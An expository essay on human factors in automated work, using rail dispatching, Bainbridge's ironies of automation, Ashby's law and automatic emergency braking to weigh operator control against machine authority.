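# User autonomy and control in human-machine work systems: the human-factors case and the ethical case

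## What operators do in automated work, and what autonomy and control mean

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people work with machines, tools and procedures. One of its oldest questions is how much control a person should keep when a machine does most of the job. The question arises for every operator, meaning anyone who runs or supervises a technical system as part of their work, such as a pilot with an autopilot, a technician in a chemical plant's control room or a railway dispatcher. Human-factors researchers mostly answer it by looking at results. They argue that no designer foresees every event, so somebody on the spot must be able to step in. Some writers add an ethical argument that work which takes away people's autonomy wrongs them even if the output is good. Both arguments depend on the words "control" and "autonomy", each of which has several meanings.

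### A dispatcher and a route-setting program

A train dispatcher, called a signaller in Britain, works in a control centre and sets routes, moving the points and clearing the signals so that each train reaches its destination without colliding with another. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, traces automatic route setting on the London Underground back to 1958. On the British main lines, a computer program called Automatic Route Setting came into use around 1989, and by 2010 it ran in eleven control centres. Balfe (2010) visited signal boxes 89 times and describes the program and the people who work with it in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, a doctoral thesis partly funded by the network's owner.

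The program loads the timetable every day and sets a route ahead of each train that enters its area. When two trains need the same piece of track, it compares their priority, current delay and expected onward movements, calculates a weighted delay, and sets the route for whichever train would cause the least. It repeats the calculation every ten seconds and acts on the result immediately, so the dispatcher never has a plan to inspect in advance.

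Meanwhile the dispatcher watches, and can intervene by taking a train out of the program and routing it by hand, switching the program off for part of the area, or placing an electronic "reminder" on a signal, which stops the program from setting a route there. The railway introduced reminders for safety, to be used when a line is blocked or people are working on the track. Dispatchers now routinely use them to hold the program back because they are quick, but they can still come too late. One dispatcher on video placed two and then said "damn, too late" because the program had just set the route.

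Researchers call this supervisory control. A machine controls the process, and a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, analysed it for remote-controlled undersea vehicles and manipulators. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, built a system with the same division of labour, in which the operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task and supervises the machine as it does the well-defined parts. The supervisor's duties include planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing faults, intervening and learning from experience. The British dispatcher does a good deal of monitoring and intervening, but the department that enters the timetable and the firm that writes the rules do much of the planning and programming.

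Childerson (1990), in *Ergonomic issues in rail traffic control*, already observed that automation was making the dispatcher's role more cognitive. The dispatchers Balfe interviewed similarly said that they pressed fewer buttons but did no less thinking. Managers had also used the program to give each dispatcher more railway to control, and each workstation in the interviews had replaced two to five older signal boxes.

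### Dividing the work

The split between those who plan a job and those who carry it out is older than computers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, made it a doctrine of factory management in 1911, under which managers and engineers planned the work and workers did it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, summarise his method, known as scientific management or Taylorism: analyse each task to find the most efficient way of doing it, select workers who fit, train them to do exactly that and nothing more, and secure compliance with economic incentives.

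If a train is missing from the timetable, a dispatcher in the control centre can type in a code for a ready-made route. One dispatcher complained that some of the codes were hardly any use, while some frequent moves had no code. Balfe concluded that dispatchers should have more say in designing the codes.

By the middle of the century, engineers also had to decide how to divide work between people and machines. The best-known answer comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report by ten psychologists, edited by Paul Fitts. Its eleven comparisons of people and machines became known as the Fitts list.

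| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and varying procedures | holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| keeping large stores of information and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning and computation |
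| inductive reasoning | doing many things at once |
| judgment | |

Taken literally, the list is a rule that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But Fitts and his colleagues were writing about the machines of their day, and they warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it as a rough theory of what gets automated in practice, and it holds up fairly well as one. The critics they discuss, including Sidney Dekker and David Woods, object that automating a task changes the tasks that remain. Route setting supports their objection, because the program took over a routine chore and gave operators a new one, guessing what the program would do next.

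Hollnagel and Dekker go further and charge that the field has treated people as fallible machine parts from the start. Part of their evidence is a line they attribute to Fitts, that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The line actually comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook. The psychologist Morris Viteles quotes it in the foreword to the 1951 report to illustrate an outlook that, he writes, the field was abandoning for the principle that "machines should be made for men". Viteles also notes a dispute over whether people make extremely poor monitors and whether designers should leave monitoring to machines. He thought research could settle it, but supervisory control has since given the monitoring to people.

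The Fitts list sorts whole tasks, while Sheridan and Verplank graded how a person and a computer share a single decision, on a ten-level scale from full human control to full automation. In Sheridan's eight-step version of 1998, the computer gives no help on the lowest step. Higher up it suggests alternatives, then picks one and carries it out if the person approves, then allows only a limited time for a veto before acting. Above that it acts and informs the person afterwards, then acts and informs the person only on request, and on the top step it acts and ignores the person. The British program belongs near the top because it displays a route after setting it and gives its reasons only if the dispatcher asks, often in a form the dispatcher cannot interpret.

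A single scale, though, can't show that a system automates some parts of a task more than others. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split it into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each with its own level. The Swedish train control system STEG is a useful example. *Development And Implementation Of New Principles And Systems For Train Traffic Control* (Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues, 2010) describes how the dispatcher sees the traffic as lines on a graph of time against distance and re-plans by moving the lines. The program works out the consequences for every train and helps to spot conflicts. Uppsala University's project page, *STEG*, adds that the dispatcher can change the plan until the system carries it out. Acting is about as automatic as in Britain, but the dispatcher still makes the decisions.

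Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers learned from the single scale that more automation must mean less human control, but that a system can be high on both. STEG looks like an example. The evidence that it works better is weaker. *Future Train Traffic Control*, a thesis on its development, reports that users were satisfied, which doesn't show that trains ran more punctually.

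### Four meanings of autonomy

Engineers also apply the word autonomy to machines. *Increase Safety in Regional Networks* (2025), for example, proposes "autonomous route setting" as a supplement to existing railway equipment. Kaber (2018), in *A conceptual framework of autonomous and automated agents*, argues that researchers have confused automation with autonomy and criticised theories of one for failings that concern the other. The word is used no more consistently when it is applied to people.

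It can mean control authority, the power to start, stop, change or override what the machine does. The British dispatcher has plenty of this authority, but a safety system beneath the program, called the interlocking, blocks conflicting routes whether a person or the program requests them.

Autonomy can also mean job discretion, a worker's freedom to decide how, when and in what order to do the work. At the Edinburgh control centre, dispatchers at first preferred to work without the program, but managers insisted that they leave it on. Such an order can take away the choice of method even if dispatchers can still override the program. (The staff later came to like the program, although Balfe notes that its programming and timetable data had probably improved by then.) Blame has a similar effect. The railway attributes each delay to whoever caused it, and one dispatcher thought it better not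 to step in, because anyone who stops a stupid move by the program is then blamed for the delay. Dispatchers may therefore have good reason not to use their authority to intervene. *Strengthening Human Autonomy* (Soma, Bratteteig and colleagues, 2022) defines human autonomy as a person's overall space for action, as opposed to the degree of control. This definition is closest to job discretion.

The sense of control is a person's experience of causing and steering what happens. People can lack it even when they have ample authority. Several dispatchers could override the program at will but still found it baffling, and one joked that colleagues had dented the workstation with their heads. At another centre, the software simply followed the timetable because the railway had lacked the money to program the junctions, and the dispatcher there found it entirely predictable. The reverse also happens,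 when an operator feels no need to steer but the traffic requires it. One dispatcher turned his back on the screens while remarking how fantastic the program was, and, according to a colleague, it "signalled him into oblivion". He spent about the rest of the shift recovering.

Moral autonomy, finally, is the philosopher Immanuel Kant's term for the capacity to govern oneself by laws one gives oneself through reason. A route-setting program does not obviously affect it, because a dispatcher with no working controls could still judge an instruction to be wrong and refuse it. Full control does not guarantee moral autonomy either, since a dispatcher who has it might act only to keep delays off the record. That is closer to what Kant called heteronomy, in which the will is determined by something other than its own law.

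### The two claims

The instrumental claim is that operators need control to cope with unforeseen events, which neither the designers nor the written procedures provided for. It is mainly about control authority, and it justifies that authority by what it achieves. The dispatchers' complaint that the program is "deaf" is a small example. The program has no information that a train has broken down, so if that train has priority, the program keeps waiting for it to move and other trains stop around it. Somebody has to identify the broken-down train and remove it from the program. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic statement of this argument in 1983.

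The strong form of the claim is that operators must be able to override anything the machine does, whenever they choose. The weak form is that they need only enough control to intervene well. A single well-chosen limit that reliably prevents harm is enough to refute the strong form, and the interlocking is one example. It is compatible with the weak form, but under the strong form it would be a design error because it can block a dispatcher's command. Yet dispatchers who would not vouch for the route-setting program told Balfe that they trusted the interlocking completely.

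The weak form is more plausible but harder to pin down, because "enough" and "well" need to be defined. The thesis *The GMOC Model Supporting Development of Systems for Human Control* partly defines them through two requirements: observability, the means to see the state of the process and how it is changing, and controllability, the means to influence it. The British program falls short especially on observability. Dispatchers can override it, but they often learn of its decisions only when the route appears. The weak form therefore requires operators to have less authority than the strong form does, but more of other things, mainly a view of what the machine is about to do and time to act on it.

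The ethical claim is that denying operators autonomy treats them as mere means, in Kant's phrase. A flawless route-setting program would remove the basis for the instrumental claim but not for the ethical one, which does not depend on unforeseen events. The ethical claim gets its force from moral autonomy, but the autonomy that employers take away is usually job discretion or control authority, so the claim needs further argument to connect them. *Automation Myth #4* (2023), a paper on automation and railway staff, lists job dissatisfaction, declining motivation and reduced performance among the possible long-term consequences for operators. These are serious concerns, but they are about effects, so they belong on the instrumental side even though they have little to do with unforeseen events.

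Different evidence bears on each claim. Theory can explain why designers will always miss something, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do and whether the person on shift will do any better. Experimental results sometimes contradict what operators report. Some of the dispatchers Balfe interviewed said that the program made a disrupted day harder. Her simulator experiment, which compared three levels of automation under normal and disrupted running, indicated that the program lowered workload and improved performance overall, despite its poor feedback. But simulator sessions are short, and everyone in them expects something to happen. Accidents involve real stakes and real surprise, but accident reports cannot give a success rate, because investigators seldom write up the days when an operator put things right. Surveys of workplaces cover far more people, but workers with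 more discretion also tend to have better pay, higher rank and more interesting work, which makes the effect of discretion hard to isolate. None of this evidence can show that an employer has wronged anyone. Showing that requires moral argument, which also depends on facts about what a given job leaves people free to do.

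## The argument from events the designer did not foresee

The best-known version of the instrumental claim is in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants such as chemical works and power stations. It appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Strauch recounts in a 2017 tribute, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, that investigators found operator errors had contributed to the accident, and that managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Bainbridge answered that automation can make the operator's job harder without making the operator less necessary.

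With some help from later writers, the argument has five steps:

1. Designers cannot foresee every event that a work system will meet.
2. Machines and written procedures cover only the events that somebody foresaw.
3. When an unforeseen event occurs, somebody on the spot therefore has to complete the design.
4. That person needs knowledge of the process, current information about its state, the skill to act, and control authority.
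5. Knowledge, information and skill last only if the person keeps using them, and authority is worth little without them.

A sixth step, that operators should have full control at all times, would give the strong form of the instrumental claim, but it needs much more support than the first five steps provide.

### Finishing the design

Designers who want to remove the operator because people are unreliable tend to overlook their own unreliability. Bainbridge wrote that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures on the size of the problem, and those who had collected some were reluctant to publish them, because staff may report some kinds of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error came from. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection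 of tasks that nobody has thought about supporting.

Hollnagel and Dekker give a more general reason to expect gaps. They distinguish work as done, which is how people actually do a job, from work as imagined, which is how people assume they and others do it or should do it. Every design is a case of work as imagined, because the tool or task does not exist yet. In their view, work as imagined never matches work as done, because work is complex, imagination is limited, conditions keep changing, and organisations study what went wrong more than what went well.

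Their most useful example comes from operating theatres, where Richard Cook and David Woods studied how anaesthetic teams adapted to a new monitoring system for patients on a heart-lung machine. The teams had to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, which they could do only if someone configured the system first. Before every operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the pressure sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, even though technicians had to set it up each time.

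The designers had failed to imagine an ordinary operation in enough detail, and the people using the system had compensated for what they missed. This supports the first step of the argument better than a rare disaster would, because it shows that the design fell short on a normal working day. But the teams also had time to find a good arrangement and repeat it, and an operator in an emergency may not have that time.

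The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and the Canadian engineer Kim Vicente described this as workers finishing the design. Rasmussen distinguished behaviour based on skill, on rules and on knowledge. An experienced operator steers by practised skill and handles familiar faults by following rules, but an unfamiliar event may fit neither, and the operator then has to work out a new response from knowledge of the process. According to Strauch, Rasmussen probably influenced Bainbridge more than anyone else. Many earlier researchers had modelled the operator as a component with predictable behaviour, which could not finish a design in this way. One of them wrote in 1967 that the idea of man as a servomechanism, a device that corrects its own errors by feedback, was gaining acceptance.

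Procedures, like machines, have gaps because their designers can't foresee every event. Bainbridge thought it inadequate to expect operators to handle unfamiliar events just by consulting the manual, since no manual covers every possibility and operators have to fill in the rest. Yet plants train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. Hollnagel and Dekker add that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it, particularly in non-standard situations. A few good cases are enough to establish that, but not how often a departure makes things worse.

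To show why machines have such gaps, Hollnagel and Dekker describe a program as a finite automaton. It has sets of possible inputs, outputs and internal states. One rule determines the next state from the current state and input, and another determines the output. If an operator supplies an input outside the set, the automaton does nothing or falls back on a default. If it registers the input as a different one, it may enter a state that nobody anticipated. The route-setting program that British dispatchers called "deaf" had such a gap because it had no input for a train breakdown.

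However, the second step is too strong. A thermostat measures only temperature and can only switch the heating on or off. It still handles an open window, a cold night or a room full of guests, even if its designer thought of none of them, because it responds to the change in temperature whatever the cause. An autopilot that holds altitude handles gusts in the same way. Automation can therefore handle an unforeseen event if the event's effects change something the machine measures and one of its responses can correct them. The operator is left with events that change something the machine does not measure, exceed its power to correct, or make its usual correction the wrong one.

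Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She wanted the automatic system to monitor the variables for unusual movements as well as correct them, and to fail obviously. Versions of the Fitts list include gradual degradation of performance as a human strength, but she advised against designing machines to degrade this way, since a gradual decline is harder to notice.

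### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Supporters of operator control often appeal to a theorem from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The theorem concerns how many different responses a regulator needs, where a regulator is anything that acts to keep a system in a desired condition.

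Suppose that a system can suffer 12 disturbances and that the regulator has 3 responses. Each pairing of a disturbance with a response produces an outcome. Ashby assumes that no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Whatever policy the regulator follows, it has to spread 3 responses over 12 disturbances, so it must use at least one of them for 4 disturbances or more. (If it used each for 3 at most, it would cover only 9.) By assumption those 4 disturbances lead to 4 different outcomes. The regulator therefore cannot get the number of outcomes below 4, and in general

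number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

To hold the system to a single outcome, the regulator needs at least 12 responses, one for each disturbance. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and often measured it in logarithms, which turns the division of 12 by 3 into a subtraction. Twelve disturbances are about 3.58 bits, and three responses remove about 1.58, leaving 2 bits, or four outcomes.

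For example, a clock has only an hour hand, which a disturbance can leave at any of the twelve hours. A regulator can leave the hand there, turn it back one hour or turn it back two. It can bring the hand to 12 from 12, 1 or 2, to 3 from 3, 4 or 5, and in the same way to 6 or 9 from the remaining hours. No policy can reduce the possible final positions to fewer than these four. A regulator that must always bring the hand to 12 needs twelve different turns, from zero hours to eleven.

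The law makes precise the complaint that a rigid system cannot cope with a varied world, but it does not show that the extra variety has to come from a person. A machine with twelve responses satisfies the law as well as an operator with twelve. So does a machine with nine combined with an operator who has three others, provided that each response is used for the right disturbance. Engineers can also reduce the number of disturbances that need a response, for instance by adding a storage tank to absorb changes in supply or by building slack into a timetable.

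The assumption behind the theorem can also fail. Stopping every train in an area produces the same outcome whether the problem is a broken rail, a person on the line or a faulty signal, so whoever triggers the stop need not know which has occurred. This works only where stopping is safe and the disruption is acceptable. That is usually true for trains, but a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air.

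Ashby's table also contains every disturbance from the start, so an unforeseen event is a row that the designer left out. Using the table to argue for a human operator requires two more assumptions, that people can devise responses nobody prepared for them and that the machine in question cannot. The operating-theatre teams did devise such a response. Whether people do so reliably and whether a given machine can do it as well are empirical questions, and the answer to the second may change every few years.

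### What operators lose when the machine does the work

Bainbridge's main contribution was to ask what condition the operator would be in when something unexpected happened. She considered manual skill, long-term knowledge, "working storage", and monitoring.

Her example of manual skill is moving a process from one level to another. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Skill fades without use, especially its finer points, such as how hard to push and when. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be a beginner again, and may cause the same swings when taking over. It is then hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's corrections are causing them. Because something has probably gone wrong already, the operator also needs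 more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Long-term knowledge means understanding how the process behaves. People retrieve the knowledge they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting and seeing the results, so classroom lessons are no substitute for practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have had the chance to acquire those skills.

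Working storage is the operator's running picture of the current situation. It consists more of predictions and decisions already made, including the operator's own next actions, than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly from an automatic controller doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information. Researchers describe such an operator as "out of the loop", and many laboratory experiments have since measured the effect.

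Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance studies going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950 have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for much more than half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If the computer makes them faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator cannot verify them as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and is poorly equipped to do so if the plant brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough.

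Bainbridge argued that, because of these effects, the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She called this perhaps the final irony. Operators can also dislike working this way. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She explained that monitoring without skill is one of the worst kinds of job because it is very boring and very responsible, yet gives operators no opportunity to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires. She did not say whether the plant ran worse under manual control.

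Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, found in November 2016 that Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing Bainbridge's paper, against 564 for Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry's earlier article on cockpit automation. He concluded that the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved. Citations measure attention more than truth, however, and her paper is an argument from general psychology, supported by scattered studies and one anecdote. It does not report how often operators fail when they take over. Later writers sometimes drop her caution. She wrote that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution "may be", which Hollnagel and Dekker's summary changes to "would be".

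### Displays for events nobody planned for

To handle unforeseen events, operators need information that the designer did not select with a particular fault in mind. Rasmussen and Vicente developed ecological interface design for this purpose around 1990. They sorted events into three kinds. Operators deal with familiar events by skill and routine. Other events are unfamiliar to the operator but anticipated by the designer, who can supply a procedure or an automatic response. When neither anticipated the event, the operator can rely only on an understanding of how the process works. The display should therefore show the constraints that govern the process, such as conservation of mass and energy, and connect the plant's purpose with its physical parts.

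For example, a conventional display for a water tank shows the inflow, the outflow and the level as three separate numbers, perhaps with an alarm for a low level. An ecological display links them in one figure, so the operator can see whether the level is changing as the two flows imply. If inflow equals outflow but the level is falling, the figure looks wrong. The tank may be leaking or a sensor may be faulty, and the operator has reason to investigate well before the low-level alarm sounds, even if the designer never considered a leak at that spot.

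Vicente reviewed the experiments in 2002 and concluded that such displays improved performance on problem-solving tasks, but he noted that nobody had yet tested one with professional workers on a full-fidelity simulator. Hollnagel and Dekker are less enthusiastic about the approach and mention it only as an attempt that has not made modern technology intuitive, since hardly anyone can fly an airliner or run a nuclear plant without long training. Bainbridge had raised a different doubt before the approach had a name. People remember information better when they have worked to understand it, so a display that makes a process effortless to read might leave operators knowing less about it. This was speculation, and a short experiment is unlikely to detect an effect on learning over months or years.

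### Re-planning train traffic in Sweden

Researchers at Uppsala University turned similar ideas into a working system. Their GMOC model is named for goals, models, observability and controllability. Tschirner (2015), in *The GMOC Model*, traces it to control theory and to research on decision making in changing situations. The operator needs clear goals, which are states to reach or maintain, and a mental model of the task, the process and the control environment. The work system has to provide observability and controllability. What Bainbridge calls knowledge corresponds roughly to the mental model, and what she calls current information corresponds roughly to observability. Controllability covers both control authority and whether using that authority has any effect.

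Sweden manages its trains from eight control centres. In *STEG+CATO*, a presentation from a software firm and the national transport administration, Joborn and Hammarberg report that each centre has 5 to 15 separate control areas. They list a heavy mental load and difficulty knowing where trains are among the dispatcher's problems. The screens show which section of track a train occupies, but a section can be several kilometres long. Dispatchers kept the traffic plan on a paper graph. Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues (2004), in *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time*, found that dispatchers had to piece together a picture of the traffic from separate information systems and long experience, which took up attention they needed for solving problems.

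In GMOC terms, observability was poor, and dispatchers had to rely on their mental models to make up for it. The researchers also thought the method of control was wrong. Dispatchers worked by exception, waiting for a conflict and then dealing with it by setting signals and switches. STEG moved the paper graph onto a screen so that dispatchers could re-plan before a conflict arose.

STEG went into service at the Norrköping control centre in April 2008, on part of the main line from Stockholm to the south. Uppsala University describes a first evaluation in May, changes to the system, and a second evaluation in November and December using observation, interviews, questionnaires, video, operators' diaries and logs of control tasks. Isaksson-Lutteman, Kauppi and colleagues report in *Operative tests of a new system for train traffic control* (2009) that, over six months of operation, STEG supported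 the control tasks efficiently and dispatchers accepted it well. Tschirner adds that better observability helped dispatchers form more adequate mental models, took less of their mental capacity and made their traffic plans more precise.

The precision of the plans is the most interesting of these results because it concerns the work, while the rest mostly concern the people doing it. But the people who evaluated STEG in 2009 had also designed it, and dispatchers who had helped shape it and felt actively involved had reason to judge it generously. The trial also didn't directly test the argument about unforeseen events, since every railway plans for late trains. It supports the narrower point that operators re-plan better when they can see how the process is developing.

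The project also showed that authority over the machine can give less control than it seems to. A dispatcher can redraw a train's path in seconds, but a driver who does not know of the change may hurry towards a red signal. Tschirner concluded that dispatchers would gain better control only if they worked from a shared real-time plan and drivers received current information about surrounding traffic. His studies indicated that advisory systems giving drivers this information reduce the need for re-planning and save energy. A later version, MULTI-STEG, let several dispatchers share information that each had previously kept in their head. *Future Train Traffic Control* reports that users found it efficient, despite complications caused by mistakes in introducing it.

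Older methods remained in use after STEG was introduced. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, describe Swedish dispatchers using a big paper sheet and a low level of automation. The dispatchers can turn on functions that operate several switches in a row automatically, but they usually leave them off because the functions interfere with how far ahead the dispatchers are thinking. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes similar results from the Netherlands, where automatic train operation increased traffic controllers' workload because its information did not fit their existing traffic management systems and procedures.

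The Uppsala group also argues, in *Recognizing Complexity* (Andersson, Jansson and colleagues, 2014), that designers should show the complexity of the process and remove only the complexity of the computer system, because skilled professionals can use an almost unlimited amount of information if it is relevant and the display suits human perception. "Almost unlimited" surely overstates it, but the advice fits the problem of unforeseen events, since a designer who hides a detail has to be confident that nobody will ever need it. Dispatchers also know things that no display contains. Two researchers from Uppsala University studied the eight control centres over two and a half years and found that staff had built up a detailed practical knowledge of stretches of railway they never visited, which they used to predict problems and to interpret scraps of information about distant events.

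### From somebody to full control

The five steps, with the second weakened, make a good case that somebody should be able to act when an unforeseen event occurs. They don't show how much that person should control before then, or whether the machine may act first. Bainbridge's own advice depends mostly on how much time there is and whether the process can safely stop.

| Situation | Bainbridge's recommendation |
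|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | The machine shuts the process down |
| The process can wait several minutes | An operator can diagnose the problem and shut down by hand |
| The failure is faster, but leaves some time | The operator buys time with highly practised responses; if these take too many actions, the machine does some of them |
| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning | The machine responds |

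Her example of the last case is a pressurised water reactor. She explained that an operator who had controlled the plant by hand all day would be no better placed, because nothing in the preceding minutes would have hinted at the failure. "Reliable automatic response is necessary" in such cases, whatever it costs, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Strauch quotes those five words as a call for operators to gain enough experience to react automatically. That reading is hardly possible in context, because Bainbridge is discussing whether a person or a machine should respond, and she mentions practised human reactions only afterwards, for slower failures.

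The concession rules out giving operators full control at all times. If they could block the reactor's automatic response whenever they chose, they could disable the only measure that works in the time available. Lundberg and colleagues note that Sweden's railway, like Britain's with its interlocking, leaves hazardous situations to low-level safety systems.

A defender of the strong form might reply that automatic responses also have to be designed, and that the designer may not have foreseen a particular fast failure. That is possible, but the operator would probably miss it too. A general response such as a shutdown offers some protection, because it requires a recognisable symptom but not a diagnosis. If stopping is dangerous and the event is sudden and new, neither the operator nor the machine can respond well, and the only part of Bainbridge's scheme that still applies is her advice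 not to build the process.

Keeping operators' skills from fading does not require permanent control either. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that suggestion was "laughable". Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies and include rare events known to the trainer but not the trainee. These measures require regular practice, which takes up a small part of the working week.

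Working storage is a better reason for keeping operators involved all the time. Operators can't build up a picture of the current traffic in advance through training, and the picture goes out of date within a shift. But they can keep it current without performing every action. Dispatchers using STEG have to follow the traffic because they make the plan, even though the machine sets the routes. The British dispatchers described earlier could override their program at any moment, yet often learned of its decisions only when a route appeared. Planning continuously seems to do more to prepare operators for a surprise than being able to override the machine at any time.

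Operators sometimes think better when they have less to control. Bainbridge cites a study by Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They reported more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency, and Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think. Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young found that manual control gave better results with a single control loop, but an autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator. Requiring pilots to always fly by hand would have made performance worse in the simulator, which is closer to real flying.

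Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have enough time, but are less effective when they are rushed. So the case for relying on an operator is strongest when an event is new and develops slowly, such as a train breaking down at an awkward junction, and weakest when it is fast and well understood. In many events between these extremes, the operator has perhaps half a minute to act and may or may not understand what is happening. Whether to rely on the operator or the machine then depends on how likely each is to be right and how much harm a delay would do. Later researchers have tried to calculate this with formal models.

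## When the machine should be able to overrule the operator

Inagaki and Sheridan made such a calculation for car driving in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012). Toshiyuki Inagaki is a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and Thomas Sheridan co-wrote the ten-level scale of automation. They argued against the common design principle that a person must always have final authority over the automation. That principle restates the strong form of the instrumental claim.

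They argue that a computer can already detect a danger, detect that the person in charge has not reacted, and respond, but under the principle it is allowed only to sound a warning. People ignore some warnings and need time to understand the others. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) quotes William Rouse's related point from 1988 that someone with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably do the task without it. An aid that waits for instructions is therefore least likely to get them when the person most needs help. In one experiment that Inagaki cites, tired people were less likely to switch on automation meant to relieve them.

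Giving operators authority also exposes them to blame. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt it is wise to hold operators responsible for an accident just because they had full authority, if they had almost no time to use it.

### Warning the driver or braking

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard. A computer in the following car judges whether the traffic is dangerous and, if so, whether the driver is braking. When it finds danger and no braking, it either warns the driver or applies the brakes. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two judgements fail independently, which gives

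chance that a warning prevents the accident = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects the inaction) × P(driver responds in time)

chance that automatic braking prevents it = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects the inaction)

The extra factor cannot exceed one, so automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, and more if any driver fails to respond. This holds even if the computer often misses dangers, because its misses affect both methods equally.

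False alarms are equally common whether the system warns the driver or brakes automatically. A needless warning is annoying and may make drivers stop trusting the system, while needless emergency braking can cause the car behind to run into them. The system could reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but a warning might then come too late for the driver to use.

Lawmakers and regulators were slow to accept automatic intervention. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, concedes that a car that acts on its own decision does not fully comply. Japanese regulators also feared that drivers would stop paying attention, so carmakers designed automatic brakes to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid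 it. Inagaki thought this fear was misplaced for emergency brakes. They work for only a few seconds, too short a time for the driver to do anything else, and a driver who finds that they are not working has no time to step in, so relying on them would mean risking one's life for no benefit. European regulators have since made them compulsory in new cars.

### Weighing missed dangers against false alarms

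Inagaki and Sheridan calculate the probabilities but discuss the consequences only in words. A small example can illustrate how to combine the two, though all its numbers are invented.

An alarm sounds. Let p be the chance that it is right, h the chance that the operator acts in time when it is right, and f the chance that the operator acts when it is wrong. M is the loss from not acting when action is needed, and W is the loss from acting wrongly. If the machine acts on every alarm, the expected loss is (1 − p)W. If the operator decides, it is p(1 − h)M + (1 − p)fW. Letting the machine act is better when

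p(1 − h)M > (1 − p)(1 − f)W.

The left side is the expected loss from real dangers the operator would fail to deal with, and the right side is the expected loss from false alarms the operator would have recognized as false.

When h = 0.6, f = 0.5, M = 100 and W = 20, and the alarm is right nine times out of ten, the left side is 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1, so the machine should act. If the alarm is right only one time in ten, the left side is 4 and the right side is 9, so the operator should decide. The two sides are equal when the alarm is right one time in five (p = 0.2). Changing the other numbers moves this threshold a long way.

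| Invented case | h | f | M | W | The machine should act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| An operator who is well informed and in practice | 0.95 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 0.78 |
| No time for the operator to do anything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0.17 |
| Acting wrongly is as bad as not acting | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.56 |

The case in which the operator has no time to respond corresponds to Bainbridge's fast failures. She and the designers of ecological displays hoped to produce well-informed operators, and such an operator should keep the decision unless the alarm is usually right.

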